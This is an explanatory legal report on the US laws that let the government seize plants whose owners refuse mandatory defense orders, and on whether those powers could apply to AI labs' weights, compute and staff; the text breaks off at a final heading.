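# Government seizure of plants for refusing mandatory defense orders, and whether it could reach AI labs

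## What a mandatory defense order is and which laws back it with seizure

A mandatory order is a government order for goods that the recipient must by law accept and put ahead of its other work. The United States has had laws for such orders since the First World War, and most orders today are issued under the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA). A company that refuses one risks a fine, a court order, and prison for the people responsible. A few little-used statutes with older roots also let the President send in a government agency to take over the company's plant and run it. Congress wrote those statutes for steel mills, mines and shipyards. It is unclear whether they could work against an AI lab, a company that trains and serves the most capable AI models. The answer depends on how each statute defines the order, the refusal and the property to be seized.

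### An order and a refusal

Suppose a company makes batteries for cordless tools, and the Army wants 50,000 of them for field radios by March. The Army's purchase order carries a priority rating, which makes it a rated order under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), the Commerce Department regulation for such orders. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) requires the order to include a statement that it is "certified for national defense use" and that the recipient has to follow the DPAS rules. If the company has already promised its spring output to a toolmaker and cannot fill both orders on time, it must fill the Army's first.

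The toolmaker cannot collect damages for the delay. Under the U.S. Code, a company is not liable for what it does to comply with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The company also may not charge the Army more than it charges comparable customers. The regulations let a company reject a rated order on some grounds, but *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, notes that the department in charge can override those grounds.

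If the company refuses, the government can prosecute. Willful refusal of a DPA order is a crime, and the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets the maximum at a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The Selective Service Act, which has its own provision for mandatory orders, goes up to $50,000 and three years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* (2020) lists both maximums because DPAS serves both laws. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a large company, though the prison term may worry an executive. A conviction also comes only after a trial, and it doesn't supply the batteries the Army ordered.

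An injunction is more useful when the government needs the work done quickly. Under the DPA the President may ask a court to order compliance. If the President shows that the company has violated the Act or is about to, the court "shall" grant an order, and the government need not post a bond. A company that ignored the court order would be in contempt. The company would still do the work itself, though, and might do it reluctantly.

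With seizure, the government no longer depends on the company's management and uses the factory to make the batteries itself. The DPA does not provide this remedy, although it once provided a similar one.

### What the Defense Production Act lost in 1953

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, and modeled it on the emergency powers of the Second World War. The U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) originally had seven titles for running a war economy: priorities, requisition, loans and purchases, price and wage controls, labor disputes, credit controls, and general provisions.

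Title I is the source of rated orders. It lets the President require companies to accept defense contracts and perform them before others. It also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, which means controlling how they are distributed across the economy. Rated orders are routine, and Neenan and Nicastro report that the Defense Department rates virtually every eligible contract. A "DO" rating puts an order ahead of all unrated work, and a "DX" rating, which few programs get, puts it ahead of DO orders too. The allocation power is nearly dormant, and no President has taken new action under it since the end of the Cold War.

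Title II was the requisition power. It let the President take equipment, supplies and parts, along with the materials or facilities needed to make, service or operate them, after three findings:

- the national defense needed the property;
- the need was too immediate to allow for delay or for another source of supply;
- the government had exhausted every other means of getting the property on fair and reasonable terms.

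The law did not require that the owner had refused an order, though a refusal would have been strong evidence for the last finding. The owner was entitled to just compensation, which the Fifth Amendment requires when the government takes private property. An owner who thought the amount the President set was too low could take 75 percent of it at once and sue for the rest.

Congress let Title II lapse on June 30, 1953. The titles on prices and wages, labor disputes and credit ended the same year, and Congress repealed all four in 2009. Titles I, III and VII remain, and most of their provisions need periodic renewal. The current term ends on December 11, 2026, under the stopgap funding measure described in the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

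Under Title I, the President can probably tell a company what to do with its facilities while the company goes on running them, but cannot seize a factory by "allocating" it to the government. In the 1950 text, Congress gave requisition its own title, with its own findings and payment rules, which it probably would not have needed if the allocation clause already allowed the government to take over a factory.

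Congress may narrow Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that the House Committee on Financial Services approved 41 to 0 in April. The bill would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It would also renumber Title III, on loans and purchases, as Title II, so a future reference to "Title II of the DPA" may mean loans and purchases rather than requisition.

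### The three statutes that still allow seizure

Seizure for refusing an order therefore rests on laws outside the DPA, and three survive.

The Selective Service seizure power (50 U.S.C. 3816, *Utilization of industry*) dates from 1948. It lets the President take over the plant of a company that refuses or fails to fill an order for the armed forces, in peacetime as well as in war. The wartime seizure power (10 U.S.C. 4882, *Industrial mobilization*) allows much the same for arms, ammunition and other necessary military supplies, but only "in time of war or when war is imminent". The Navy seizure power (50 U.S.C. 82) dates from March 1917, covers ships, aircraft and war material, and applies only in time of war.

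| Law | When the President can use it | Maximum criminal penalty | Clause on injunctions | Seizure after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | Peace or war | $10,000, one year in prison, or both | Yes | No |
| Selective Service seizure power | Peace or war | $50,000, three years in prison, or both | No | Yes |
| Wartime seizure power | War, or war imminent | Three years in prison and a fine | No | Yes |
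| Navy seizure power | War | None in the section | No | Yes |

None of the three requires the President to go to court before taking the plant, but all are narrower than the DPA. "National defense" in the DPA now includes homeland security, energy, space, critical infrastructure and disaster response, and federal agencies used Title I at least 73 times against COVID-19 between March 2020 and September 2021. The Selective Service power covers only goods that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces, or for the atomic energy program. So a manufacturer that refused a rated order for civilian hospital ventilators would face prosecution or an injunction under the DPA, but the President could not take its factory under the 1948 Selective Service law. He might be able to take it if the ventilators were for military field hospitals.

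### Possession, requisition and ownership

Under all three statutes, the government can take possession of a plant and run it, but the owner keeps the title and the government pays for the use. The 1948 and Title 10 sections both call this payment a rental. Work on the factory floor can change little. When President Franklin Roosevelt put a group of plants under the War Department during the Second World War, he ordered the Secretary of War to let the existing management carry on "to the maximum degree possible".

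Requisition is compulsory acquisition that doesn't depend on the owner having refused an order or failed to perform, as possession under these laws does. The Navy statute contains both powers in a single section. Its first paragraph allows possession of a factory after the owner refuses an order, and its fourth lets the President "requisition and take over" any factory, even one whose owner has never dealt with the government. The old Title II of the DPA also allowed the government to take title outright, and a former owner who wanted land back had to pay fair value for it. An owner whose plant is only possessed keeps title and has nothing to buy back. But Title II could also take just the use of a property, and the Navy's requisition is for "use or operation", so the trigger is a more reliable way to distinguish the two powers than what the government takes.

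Nationalization means that the state becomes the owner of a company or industry, usually intending to keep it. None of the three statutes transfers any shares to the government, but they also set no date by which the government must leave, so a long possession could look much like nationalization to the business's owners.

Buying shares, by contrast, gives the government part ownership of a company without control of its operations. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which Washington has bought a stake in a little over a year. The first was the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government bought 433 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion, much of which it already owed Intel in unpaid grants. The purchase made the government Intel's largest shareholder. A shareholder of that size has influence, but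 it cannot take over a plant and put its own orders first.

### The argument in 2026

These distinctions have started to matter because people in and around American politics now talk openly about taking over AI companies, and the Pentagon has already threatened one lab, Anthropic, with the DPA. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about federal stakes. The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), arguing that the government should take the companies without paying their owners, because no private group should control what Ackerman regards as a weapon of mass destruction. The piece proposes using the DPA, but the act has had no requisition title since 1953, and even that title required just compensation.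 Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, opposes both outright government ownership ("hard" nationalization) and equity stakes and profit sharing ("soft" nationalization). Thierer mainly worries that officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, which competition does better, and argues that general taxes or regulations could meet most of the concerns about AI with fewer drawbacks. Both writers are arguing about who should own or control the industry, while seizure for refusing an order is a narrower question. Someone could accept Thierer's case against state ownership and still think that a company that refuses a lawful wartime order should temporarily lose control of its plant.

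### What there is to seize in an AI lab

A seized steel mill keeps making steel if workers and ore still arrive. An AI lab is harder to picture as a plant because its offices contain desks and laptops, and a government that seized only the building would get very little.

Much of a lab's value lies in the researchers and engineers who know how to train the next model and keep the current one running. The three statutes let the government take possession of plants and factories, but nothing in them obliges employees to stay. Even the DPA's priority power expressly excludes employment contracts.

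A trained model is stored as a file of learned numbers, called weights. Training a leading model takes months and enormous sums, but a lab can keep copies of the weights in several data centers at once. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model without the lab's help, at least for a time. The weights are therefore the part of a lab that a government would probably want most, though they are also the part least like a "plant, mine, or other facility", the phrase in the 1948 law.

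Compute, the chips and data centers a lab uses to train and run its models, looks most like a factory because it has buildings, a power supply and machines that turn out a product. But labs own only some of their compute and rent much of the rest from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In a rented data center, the lab's weights sit on another company's machines, often in the same building as unrelated customers' work, and that company may never have received a mandatory order, let alone refused one.

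## The Selective Service Act power, step by step

Unlike the wartime and Navy powers, the Selective Service seizure power works in peacetime, so a government facing a refusal before a war would have to rely on it. It became law on June 24, 1948, as section 18 of the act that revived the military draft, and it carried forward a power from the 1940 draft law. Its stated aim is "prompt delivery" of goods for the armed forces. In 1948 the government had few other ways to compel delivery in peacetime, because the DPA did not pass until two years later. The draft probably also made the section easier to defend politically, since voters might have asked why manufacturers could refuse orders when Congress was about to compel young men to serve.

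Draft inductions ended after July 1, 1973, according to a note in the U.S. Code. But Congress had set no expiry date for the section on industry and amended it that November, which suggests that legislators saw some use for it without a draft.

Presidents have rarely used the section. Harry Truman did not rely on it when he seized the steel mills during a labor dispute in 1952. George H. W. Bush used it on January 8, 1991, about a week before the Gulf War began and while the DPA had lapsed, to delegate the power to place orders. Neither episode involved a seizure under the section, and its power to place orders seems to have mattered more in practice than its power to take possession of plants.

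### The finding and the goods

To order the Army's 50,000 batteries under section 3816, as it stands in the U.S. Code, the President must first determine that getting them promptly is in the interest of national security. The President does not need a declared emergency, and does not have to show that the Army tried to buy the batteries in the ordinary way or that nobody else makes them. The DPA's old requisition title required findings of that kind.

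The limit on the goods is stricter. The section covers only "articles or materials" whose procurement Congress has authorized "exclusively for the use of the armed forces", or for the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress later abolished the Commission but passed its functions to other agencies, so orders for nuclear weapons work should still qualify. The phrase "articles or materials" leaves out services, which the DPA covers, and this matters a good deal for an AI lab.

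The section's scope depends on what the word "exclusively" modifies. If it describes the goods, the section covers only things that no civilian buys, such as missiles and tank shells, and excludes a battery that also fits a cordless drill. If it describes the purchase, the battery qualifies as long as Congress authorized that purchase for the armed forces alone. The second reading fits the grammar better, because the sentence is about procurement that Congress has authorized. It also fits the section's purpose better, since an army that needs supplies quickly needs fuel and cloth as well as shells.

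Even on the second reading, the government must point to an authorization. It can do this easily for weapons. *Public Law 93-155* (1973), a defense authorization act, barred spending on aircraft, missiles, naval vessels, other weapons and military research unless Congress had specifically authorized the funds, and Congress now passes such authorizations every year. For ordinary supplies bought with general operating money, a company could argue that Congress had never authorized the purchase of that article.

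### Advice from a board that no longer exists

The text still requires the President to consult the National Security Resources Board and receive its advice before making the finding. Congress had created the board in 1947 to advise on mobilizing industry and manpower. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower moved its work to a new Office of Defense Mobilization. *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1953* (U.S. Statutes at Large, 1953) abolished the board and, in a separate section, the function of advising the President under section 18.

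The second step settles most of the question. The plan transferred the chairman's other functions but expressly excluded the consultation function, so no official inherited it. If Eisenhower had only abolished the board, a company could argue that the duty to consult had passed with the board's work, through several agencies, to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Eisenhower explained in The American Presidency Project's *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 3 of 1953* (1953) that the practical effect was to remove a statutory duty to consult another officer of the executive branch.

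A company that received an order today could still cite the words in the Code, but the argument would probably fail. The plan took effect in June 1953 and names the section, and the Code's notes refer to the plan. The board's advice never bound the President, but its loss removed a second opinion on whether the country needed the goods promptly and whether a factory that did not already make them could easily switch.

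### The order and the duty to fill it

The President can place the order through the head of any government agency, and it can go to anyone "operating a plant, mine, or other facility" capable of producing the goods, including companies that are not defense contractors. A factory counts as capable if it already makes the goods or if the President determines that its owner could readily convert it. So the Army could order radio batteries from a company that has only made toy batteries.

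The agency must tell the recipient that it is placing the order under this section. The duty to comply, the felony penalty and the seizure power all apply to orders placed under the section, so a purchase order that cited only the DPA would probably not support a seizure, even if the company plainly refused it.

The President must also give small businesses a fair share of such orders. Congress defined a small business here as one that is independently owned, has no more than 500 employees and does not dominate its industry. The section provides no remedy for a small firm that gets less than its share.

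Once the order arrives, the company must put it ahead of its other work to whatever extent the President prescribes, including work already promised to other customers or other parts of the government. It must deliver within the time the President sets "or as soon thereafter as possible". If the company and the government can't agree on a price, the company must still deliver first and then collect whatever amount is later found to be fair and just.

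Unlike the DPA, section 3816 has no clause protecting the company from claims by customers whose contracts it breaks to comply with an order. If the toolmaker sued over its late batteries, the company would have to rely on general contract law and argue that a binding government order had made timely delivery impossible.

### Refusal, possession and prison

The President can take the plant if the company "refuses or fails" in any of four ways:

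- it does not give the order the required priority, for instance by shipping to the toolmaker first;
- it misses the deadline and then does not deliver as soon as the President considers possible;
- it makes batteries of the wrong kind or quality;
- it will not supply the right batteries at the negotiated price or, if there is no agreement, at the price it is later found entitled to.

The word "fails" is broad enough to cover a company that tried its best. If its production line kept turning out defective cells, the company has failed to produce the quality the Army ordered, and under the statute's plain words it could lose its factory. The President also decides what counts as "as soon as possible" after a missed deadline, which leaves the company little room to argue that the schedule was unrealistic.

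The felony, which carries up to three years in prison, is narrower than the seizure power. It applies to a company or an officer who "willfully" fails or refuses to carry out the duties of priority and timely delivery. The managers with the defective production line should not face prosecution. The President could still take their plant, because the section treats seizure as a way of getting goods, largely regardless of fault.

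The President may take "immediate possession" of "any plant, mine, or other facility of such person" and run it through any government agency. The section does not provide for a hearing beforehand. Congress did not limit possession to the building where the company would have filled the order, but it did specify that the plant is to be used for producing "such articles or materials as may be required by the Government". An agency could read that phrase as permission to make anything the government needs. A company would answer that "such articles" means the military goods described at the start of the section. The company's reading seems sounder, because otherwise the government could respond to a refused order for Army batteries by using the factory to make civilian goods that the section does not let the President order.

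While the government holds the plant and pays rent for it, state and federal laws on employees' health, safety, security and employment standards still apply.

### A separate rule for steel

The last subsection applies only to steel. The President, acting through the Secretary of Defense, can require all American steel producers to set aside the same percentage of their output for companies that need steel to fill military orders. If a producer refuses, the armed forces can take over its plant, and the people responsible face the same maximum prison term and fine as under the general power.

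Unlike an order for batteries, a steel order sends the product to private manufacturers, so the government divides an industry's output among customers without buying anything itself. The limit on orders above $25 million applies to orders placed under another subsection, so it does not seem to cover steel. The rent provision also refers only to plants taken under the general power, though the Fifth Amendment would require payment regardless. A steelmaker can lose its plant only if it "refuses" to comply, whereas a battery maker can also lose one for failing to comply. Until 1990, if more than 10 percent of national steel output was set aside, the President had to report the share to Congress every six months.

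In 1948 Congress wrote this rule only for steel, though it could have written it for every industry. That makes it hard to argue that the general power already lets the President ration an industry's output among private buyers.

### The $25 million limit

The section had no ceiling on the size of orders for its first 25 years, until Congress added one in November 1973. If an order requires payments of more than $25 million, the government must notify the Armed Services Committees of both Houses in writing and wait until "60 days of continuous session" have passed. It may then place the order only if neither House has voted to disapprove it in that time.

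The U.S. Statutes at Large show that Congress wrote almost the same words into three other laws that day. One covered special relief for defense contractors outside the normal contract rules, another covered loans under the DPA, and the third covered advance payments on military contracts. All three let the government pay large sums to contractors on unusual terms, which was probably the main worry. Congress seems to have included mandatory orders as a fourth way of doing this. It raised the figure for contract relief to $150 million in 2022 but has never raised the one for section 3816, although $25 million in 1973 would be roughly $180 million now.

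### What the Supreme Court did to the veto

Laws at the time commonly let one House block the President. Such a provision, called a legislative veto, lets Congress, or part of it, cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) traces the legislative veto to a 1932 law on government reorganization and counts hundreds of statutes that contained one by the early 1980s.

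The U.S. Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) by holding it unconstitutional. Jagdish Rai Chadha had come to the United States on a student visa and stayed after it expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the House of Representatives used a legislative veto to overrule that decision for him and five other people. The majority reasoned that a vote that changes people's legal rights and duties is legislation, which must pass both Houses and go to the President to sign or reject. The House's vote to deport Chadha met neither requirement.

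The same reasoning applies to section 3816. Suppose the Army proposed a $100 million battery order and the Senate alone voted against it. That vote would cancel a power the President has by law and free the company from a duty, without the agreement of the House or the President. A court would be very unlikely to enforce the vote. The House's *Legislative Procedures Enacted in Law* advises reading such clauses in light of *Chadha* and notes that Congress has since rewritten several of them to require a joint resolution, which goes to the President like a bill.

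Congress has left the veto in section 3816 unchanged, though it had a good opportunity to rewrite it in 1990. That year, a single title of a defense act repealed the section's requirement for a steel report every six months and removed the one-House veto from the law on contract relief.

### Whether the power survives without the veto

When a court strikes down part of a law, it must decide whether the rest can stand, a question lawyers call severability. The leading case on severing legislative vetoes is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987). A 1978 law deregulating the airlines required them to give hiring preference to workers who lost their jobs, and either House of Congress could veto the Labor Department's rules for the program. Fourteen airlines argued that if the veto was invalid, the hiring requirement was too. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that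 the rest of a law stands unless Congress would not have enacted it without the invalid part. Only one member of Congress had mentioned the veto during debate on the airline law.

Under that test, one could argue that the President can no longer place orders above $25 million at all. The Court accepted that some grants of power may be so broad or so controversial that Congress would have refused to make them "without a strong oversight mechanism". The power to place large mandatory orders is plausibly one of them, since such an order can end with the government running a private factory. The 1973 Congress was also reluctant to trust the executive with money. The same act cut off funds for combat in Indochina and made the Pentagon pay the builder of the C-5A transport plane through a special bank account open to audit. The battery order is also not much like the airline case. In that case,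 Congress had spelled out the hiring duty in such detail that the Labor Department had little left to decide, whereas under section 3816 the President decides what to order, how much, from whom and by when.

The section's history suggests the opposite. Congress granted this same power in 1948 with no ceiling and no veto, and left it unchanged for 25 years, so it is hard to argue that Congress would never have granted the power without those limits. Congress also controls the money in other ways, because the section covers only goods whose purchase Congress has authorized, and the purchase needs an appropriation. In *Alaska Airlines*, the justices treated control over appropriations as a reason Congress might have less need of a veto.

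Precedent also favors keeping the power to place large orders. The Congressional Research Service finds that lower courts since 1987 have generally cut out the veto and kept the rest of the law. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes a 1985 case in which a district court removed the veto from a federal pay law but kept the President's power to set alternative pay plans. The immigration law in *Chadha* had an express clause preserving the rest of the law if any part proved invalid, which helped. Section 3816 has no such clause, but the Court held in *Alaska Airlines* that the lack of one creates no presumption against keeping the remainder. On balance, the power to place large orders very probably survives.

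### Whether the 60-day wait survives

If the power survives, the government would also want to remove the waiting period. Its lawyers could argue that the notice, the wait and the veto form a single exception, written in one sentence, and that the 60 days existed to give either House time to vote. Without a valid vote to wait for, they could say, the delay only hinders "prompt delivery". They could also distinguish the airline law, which had two separate periods where section 3816 has only one. That law set a 30-day wait after reporting to committees and a 60-day period for the veto, so the Court could strike the veto and leave the 30-day wait in place.

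A company resisting an early order would reply that a wait is useful to Congress even without a veto, because members can use the time to hold hearings, put pressure on the Pentagon or pass a law against the order. The U.S. Supreme Court described the airline law's wait similarly, and cited its earlier statement in *Chadha* that notice and delay without the veto would resemble an ordinary "report and wait" provision. Such provisions are lawful, and the Court approved one in 1941.

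The company could also cite Congress's later changes to the law on contract relief. The amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *National Defense Contracts* show that Congress removed both the wait and the veto from that law in November 1990. Five months later it restored the wait, backdated to the day after the repeal, but not the veto. This doesn't prove what the 1973 Congress wanted, but it clearly shows that a later Congress thought a 60-day wait was worth having by itself. Courts also tend to strike no more of a law than they have to, so the company has the better argument.

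The President might instead challenge the waiting period directly, arguing that Congress can lengthen it by going into recess and that the executive cannot override it in an emergency. Two federal appeals courts that upheld a statutory pause on disputed government contracts gave some weight to officials' power to override it when necessary. Still, the Congressional Research Service sees no constitutional problem in a fixed waiting period that excludes days when Congress is away.

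These questions matter because seizure depends on a valid order. Suppose the Army placed a $100 million order on the tenth day of a 60-day wait, and the company refused it. If the wait is still law, the order was not placed under the section, and the President has no power to take the company's plant. A disapproving vote by one House would not invalidate the order in court. It might still make a President hesitate, since the executive depends on Congress for money and sometimes respects vetoes it could legally ignore.

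### A notice sent in December 2026

The 60-day count excludes days when either House is adjourned for more than three days to a fixed date, and a final adjournment (*sine die*) breaks the count. Shorter breaks are included. In recent years both Houses have often held brief formal sessions every third day during recesses, so on paper they are hardly ever away for longer than three days.

Suppose the Pentagon notifies the committees of the $100 million battery order on Monday, December 7, 2026. The count starts the next day and can reach 26 by January 2. Those days no longer count once the current Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, because its final adjournment breaks the continuity, even if members leave early for Christmas. To finish the wait within this Congress, the Pentagon would have had to send its notice by November 3, and neither House could have taken a long recess.

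The 60-day count begins again when the new Congress meets. The section does not clearly require a second notice, because the 60 days only have to come after the date of the first. A careful agency would send one anyway, since the House appoints its committees anew every two years. If the new Congress convenes on January 3, the dates are as follows.

| Assumption | Sixtieth day | Earliest date for the order |
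|---|---|---|
| The December notice stands and there are no long recesses | March 3, 2027 | March 4, 2027 |
| The Pentagon sends a new notice on January 4 | March 5, 2027 | March 6, 2027 |
| The December notice stands, but Congress is away from February 13 to 21 | March 12, 2027 | March 13, 2027 |
| The change of Congress does not break the count | February 5, 2027 | February 6, 2027 |
| The waiting period fell with the veto | None | December 7, 2026 |

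The February 6 date depends on a technical argument. If the old Congress expired without either House formally adjourning *sine die*, the government could argue that the count was never interrupted. A court would probably reject that argument, because the session would still have ended with the old Congress.

The waiting-period rule is stricter under section 3816 than for contract relief. When Congress restored the waiting period in the contract law in 1991, it provided that only the adjournment at the end of a two-year Congress breaks the count. Under section 3816, the adjournment between the two annual sessions also breaks it, so an adjournment is likely to break the count for a notice sent late in any year.

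### Keeping an order under $25 million

The easiest way to avoid the wait is to place smaller orders. The limit applies to an "order" that requires payments of more than $25 million, and Congress did not say that several orders to the same company should be added together. If the Army wanted a million batteries at $100 each, it could place five orders of 200,000 batteries, each worth $20 million, and on a literal reading it would not have to notify the committees of any of them.

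A court might treat orders split up to avoid the limit as a single order. Five orders signed on the same day for the same battery from the same factory are hard to distinguish from one, and the limit would mean very little if the government could avoid it with extra paperwork. The government's position would be much stronger if the orders followed real divisions in the work, such as different products, different plants, or a new order each quarter as needs became clear. The text offers little guidance on cases in between.

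Setting an artificially low price is less promising. The government owes fair and just compensation whatever price the order sets, so if the batteries are worth $40 million, it must pay $40 million even if the order is priced at $24 million. An order with no agreed price, which the section allows, is a harder case. The Army might estimate the cost in good faith at $22 million, and the company might later prove that it was owed $30 million. The company would then argue that the order had been invalid from the start. The government would answer that courts must apply the limit based on what officials knew when they placed the order, since otherwise nobody could tell whether an order was valid until the price dispute had ended. That answer seems reasonable for an honest estimate, but much less so for one suspiciously close to the limit, such as $24.9 million.

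The size of the order may matter less for seizure than it appears. The $25 million limit applies to payments under the order, and rent for a seized plant is a separate payment under a separate subsection. Congress also did not require a seizure to be proportionate to the refused order. Under the Act's plain words, a company that refused a $5 million order, placed with no notice to Congress and no waiting period, could immediately lose possession of "any" of its facilities, including one that costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to rent.

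## The wartime powers in Title 10 and the Navy statute

Section 4882 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code gives the President a seizure power that applies only when the country is at war or war is imminent, and it defines neither condition. Under this section, the President could place a $100 million battery order without notifying Congress or waiting 60 days. The section is much shorter than the Selective Service section and leaves out most of its limits. The President does not have to show that Congress authorized the goods exclusively for the armed forces, set aside a share of orders for small businesses, or tell the company which law the order rests on.

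### What the President can order

The President places the order "through the head of any department", so it could come from the Secretary of Energy as well as the Secretary of Defense. The order may cover "necessary products or materials" of a type the recipient usually makes or can make. The Army's radio batteries would clearly qualify even if they also fit a cordless drill. Like the Selective Service law, the section does not mention services.

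An order can also go to an "organized manufacturing industry". The section does not define this phrase, which dates from 1916, but it seems to allow a single order to an industry with some common organization, such as a trade association. If some companies in the industry comply and others do not, it is unclear who has refused the order. A company whose trade association refused would surely argue that it had not refused the order itself. A department could avoid the problem by ordering from companies by name.

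The recipient must comply and put the order ahead of every order not placed under the same subsection. This priority is automatic, whereas under the Selective Service law the President decides how much priority an order gets. Read literally, section 4882 would put a battery order ahead of even a DX-rated order that rested on the DPA alone.

### What counts as a refusal

The President may take a plant if the person or industry that owns or operates it refuses to do any of three things:

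- give the order priority;
- make the arms, ammunition, parts or supplies in the kind, quantity or quality ordered;
- furnish them at a price that the department head has determined to be reasonable.

Under section 4882, the department head alone sets the price of an order, whereas the Selective Service law leaves it to negotiation or a later award. A company that insisted on $120 a battery when the department head had set $100 would be refusing the order, and the government could seize its plant. The government still owes "fair and just compensation" for the goods, so the company would do better to deliver at $100 and sue for the difference.

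The 1948 Selective Service law allows seizure when a company "refuses or fails", but section 4882 requires a refusal. A company that kept producing defective battery cells could lose its plant under the 1948 law but probably not under section 4882, because it was trying to fill the order. Section 4882 does not list late delivery as a ground for seizure either, so the government would have to argue that the delay was really a refusal. That argument is plausible if the company accepted a large order and then assigned two workers to it. Attaching conditions would probably count as a refusal too. A company that offered the batteries only if the Army kept them out of certain weapons would be turning down the order the department head had actually placed.

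The criminal penalty covers more conduct than the seizure power. It applies to anyone who "fails to comply with this section", and the text does not require the failure to be willful. Read literally, it would let the managers with the defective production line keep their plant but expose them to up to three years in prison, the reverse of their position under the Selective Service law. Courts usually presume that a serious crime requires a guilty state of mind even when the text doesn't mention one, so a prosecution for an honest failure would probably not succeed.

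### Which plants the government can take

A plant qualifies if it is equipped to make arms, ammunition, their parts, or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". It also qualifies if the department head thinks it is "capable of being readily transformed" into such a plant. The supplies category is the broadest because it includes ordinary goods such as food and batteries. The department head's opinion matters only for whether a plant could be converted. A company could dispute whether its plant is already equipped for military work, since that is a question of fact.

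As under the Selective Service law, the government can seize plants other than the one where the company would have filled the order. If the battery maker also owned a chemical works that could make explosives, the President could take that instead. Each plant has to meet the test separately, though, so a company's shops and offices should be safe from seizure.

The power to place orders is broader than the power to seize plants. An order can be for any "necessary" product, and the subsection on orders does not mention the armed forces. Suppose a manufacturer refused in wartime to prioritize an order for civilian hospital ventilators. Its factory could also make ventilators for field hospitals, so it would count as a plant that makes military supplies, and the President could arguably seize it. The company would reply that "necessary" means necessary for the war effort, because the section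 is about industrial mobilization. That seems reasonable, but civilian hospitals may well be part of a war effort.

Once it has taken possession of a plant, the government may make any "products that are needed in time of war or when war is imminent". It could seize a plant in a dispute over a battery order and then make fuzes there. Under the Selective Service law, an owner could object that the government may make only the goods the section covers, but that objection would be weak here.

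The section covers only manufacturing. If the owner of a plant that can manufacture refuses to do so, the government may manufacture in the owner's place. The section therefore fits an AI lab less well than the Selective Service power, which covers any "other facility" and "furnishing" goods as well as producing them.

### From section 120 to section 4882

Congress created the power in section 120 of the National Defense Act, approved on June 3, 1916 (U.S. Congress, 1916). The requirement of war or imminent war and the three refusals are essentially the same today. The main differences are in who makes the decisions. Under the 1916 law, the head of any department could place an order and take possession, but the Secretary of War judged whether a plant was convertible and what price was reasonable, and the Army's Ordnance Department ran the plant. The supplies had to be for the Army, and the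 maximum fine was $50,000.

Congress seems to have expected extensive planning to support the power. Section 120 required the Secretary of War to list every private arms plant, identify other factories worth converting to ammunition production, and prepare a conversion plan for each one. The same act provided $20 million for government plants to produce nitrates for explosives and set up a five-member board to study whether the government should make its own arms. Because Congress was already considering public arms factories, it may not have found it strange for the Army to run a private one. The planning duty has since weakened, and the section next to 4882 now provides only that the Secretary of Defense "may" keep a list of arms plants and obtain information about them.

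The section has moved several times:

| Date | Place in the law |
|---|---|
| 1916 | Section 120 of the National Defense Act, later classified as 50 U.S.C. 80 |
| 1956 | 10 U.S.C. 4501, with a similar provision at 10 U.S.C. 9501 |
| November 1993 | 10 U.S.C. 2538 |
| January 2022 | 10 U.S.C. 4882 |

The two 1956 sections were in the Army and Air Force parts of Title 10. In 1993 Congress repealed both and enacted a single section, and the repeal note for section 4501 on OpenJurist refers to section 2538. The 1993 version let the President use the power only through the Secretary of Defense. Ten months later, in October 1994, Congress changed this to "the head of any department" throughout, including for the judgments on price and conversion. In that respect the present section is broader than the 1916 law, which reserved those judgments for the Secretary of War.

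The old section numbers can cause confusion because the DPA now begins at 50 U.S.C. 4501. A reference to "section 4501" may mean the DPA, which has no seizure power, or the former section of Title 10, which had one.

### Whether Congress must declare war

A declaration of war clearly satisfies the condition. The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* (2014) lists 11 declarations in five wars, the last against Romania on June 5, 1942. If the power required a declaration, the President could not have used it during the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq.

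Section 4882 and the Navy statute probably do not require a declaration of war. When Congress wanted to require one, it often wrote "declared by the Congress" after the word "war", as it did in the law on selling from the national stockpile of defense materials. It did not do so in either statute. The Congressional Research Service places both among the laws that take effect whenever a state of war exists, declared or not. Section 4882 also applies when war is imminent, which is usually before any declaration.

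The Supreme Court regarded an undeclared conflict as a war as early as 1800. *Bas v. Tingy* arose from the naval fighting with France, which Congress had authorized without a declaration. Justice Samuel Chase wrote that Congress could declare a general war or wage one "limited in place, in objects, and in time".

When Congress authorizes the use of force, it does not automatically bring these wartime powers into effect, although a state of war may follow once the fighting starts. The executive branch has sometimes read such authorizations broadly. After 2001 it argued that the authorization against those responsible for the September 11 attacks also permitted detention and surveillance inside the United States, partly because the Supreme Court had called detaining enemy fighters "a fundamental incident of waging war". That argument would be difficult to extend to factories, because capturing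 enemy soldiers is part of fighting in a way that taking over an American company is not, and Congress has already set the conditions for taking a plant.

A presidential declaration of national emergency is not enough either, because Section 4882 and the Navy statute mention only war. Many other emergency powers apply in "war or national emergency", and Presidents declare emergencies far more often than Congress declares war.

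### How courts have read similar words

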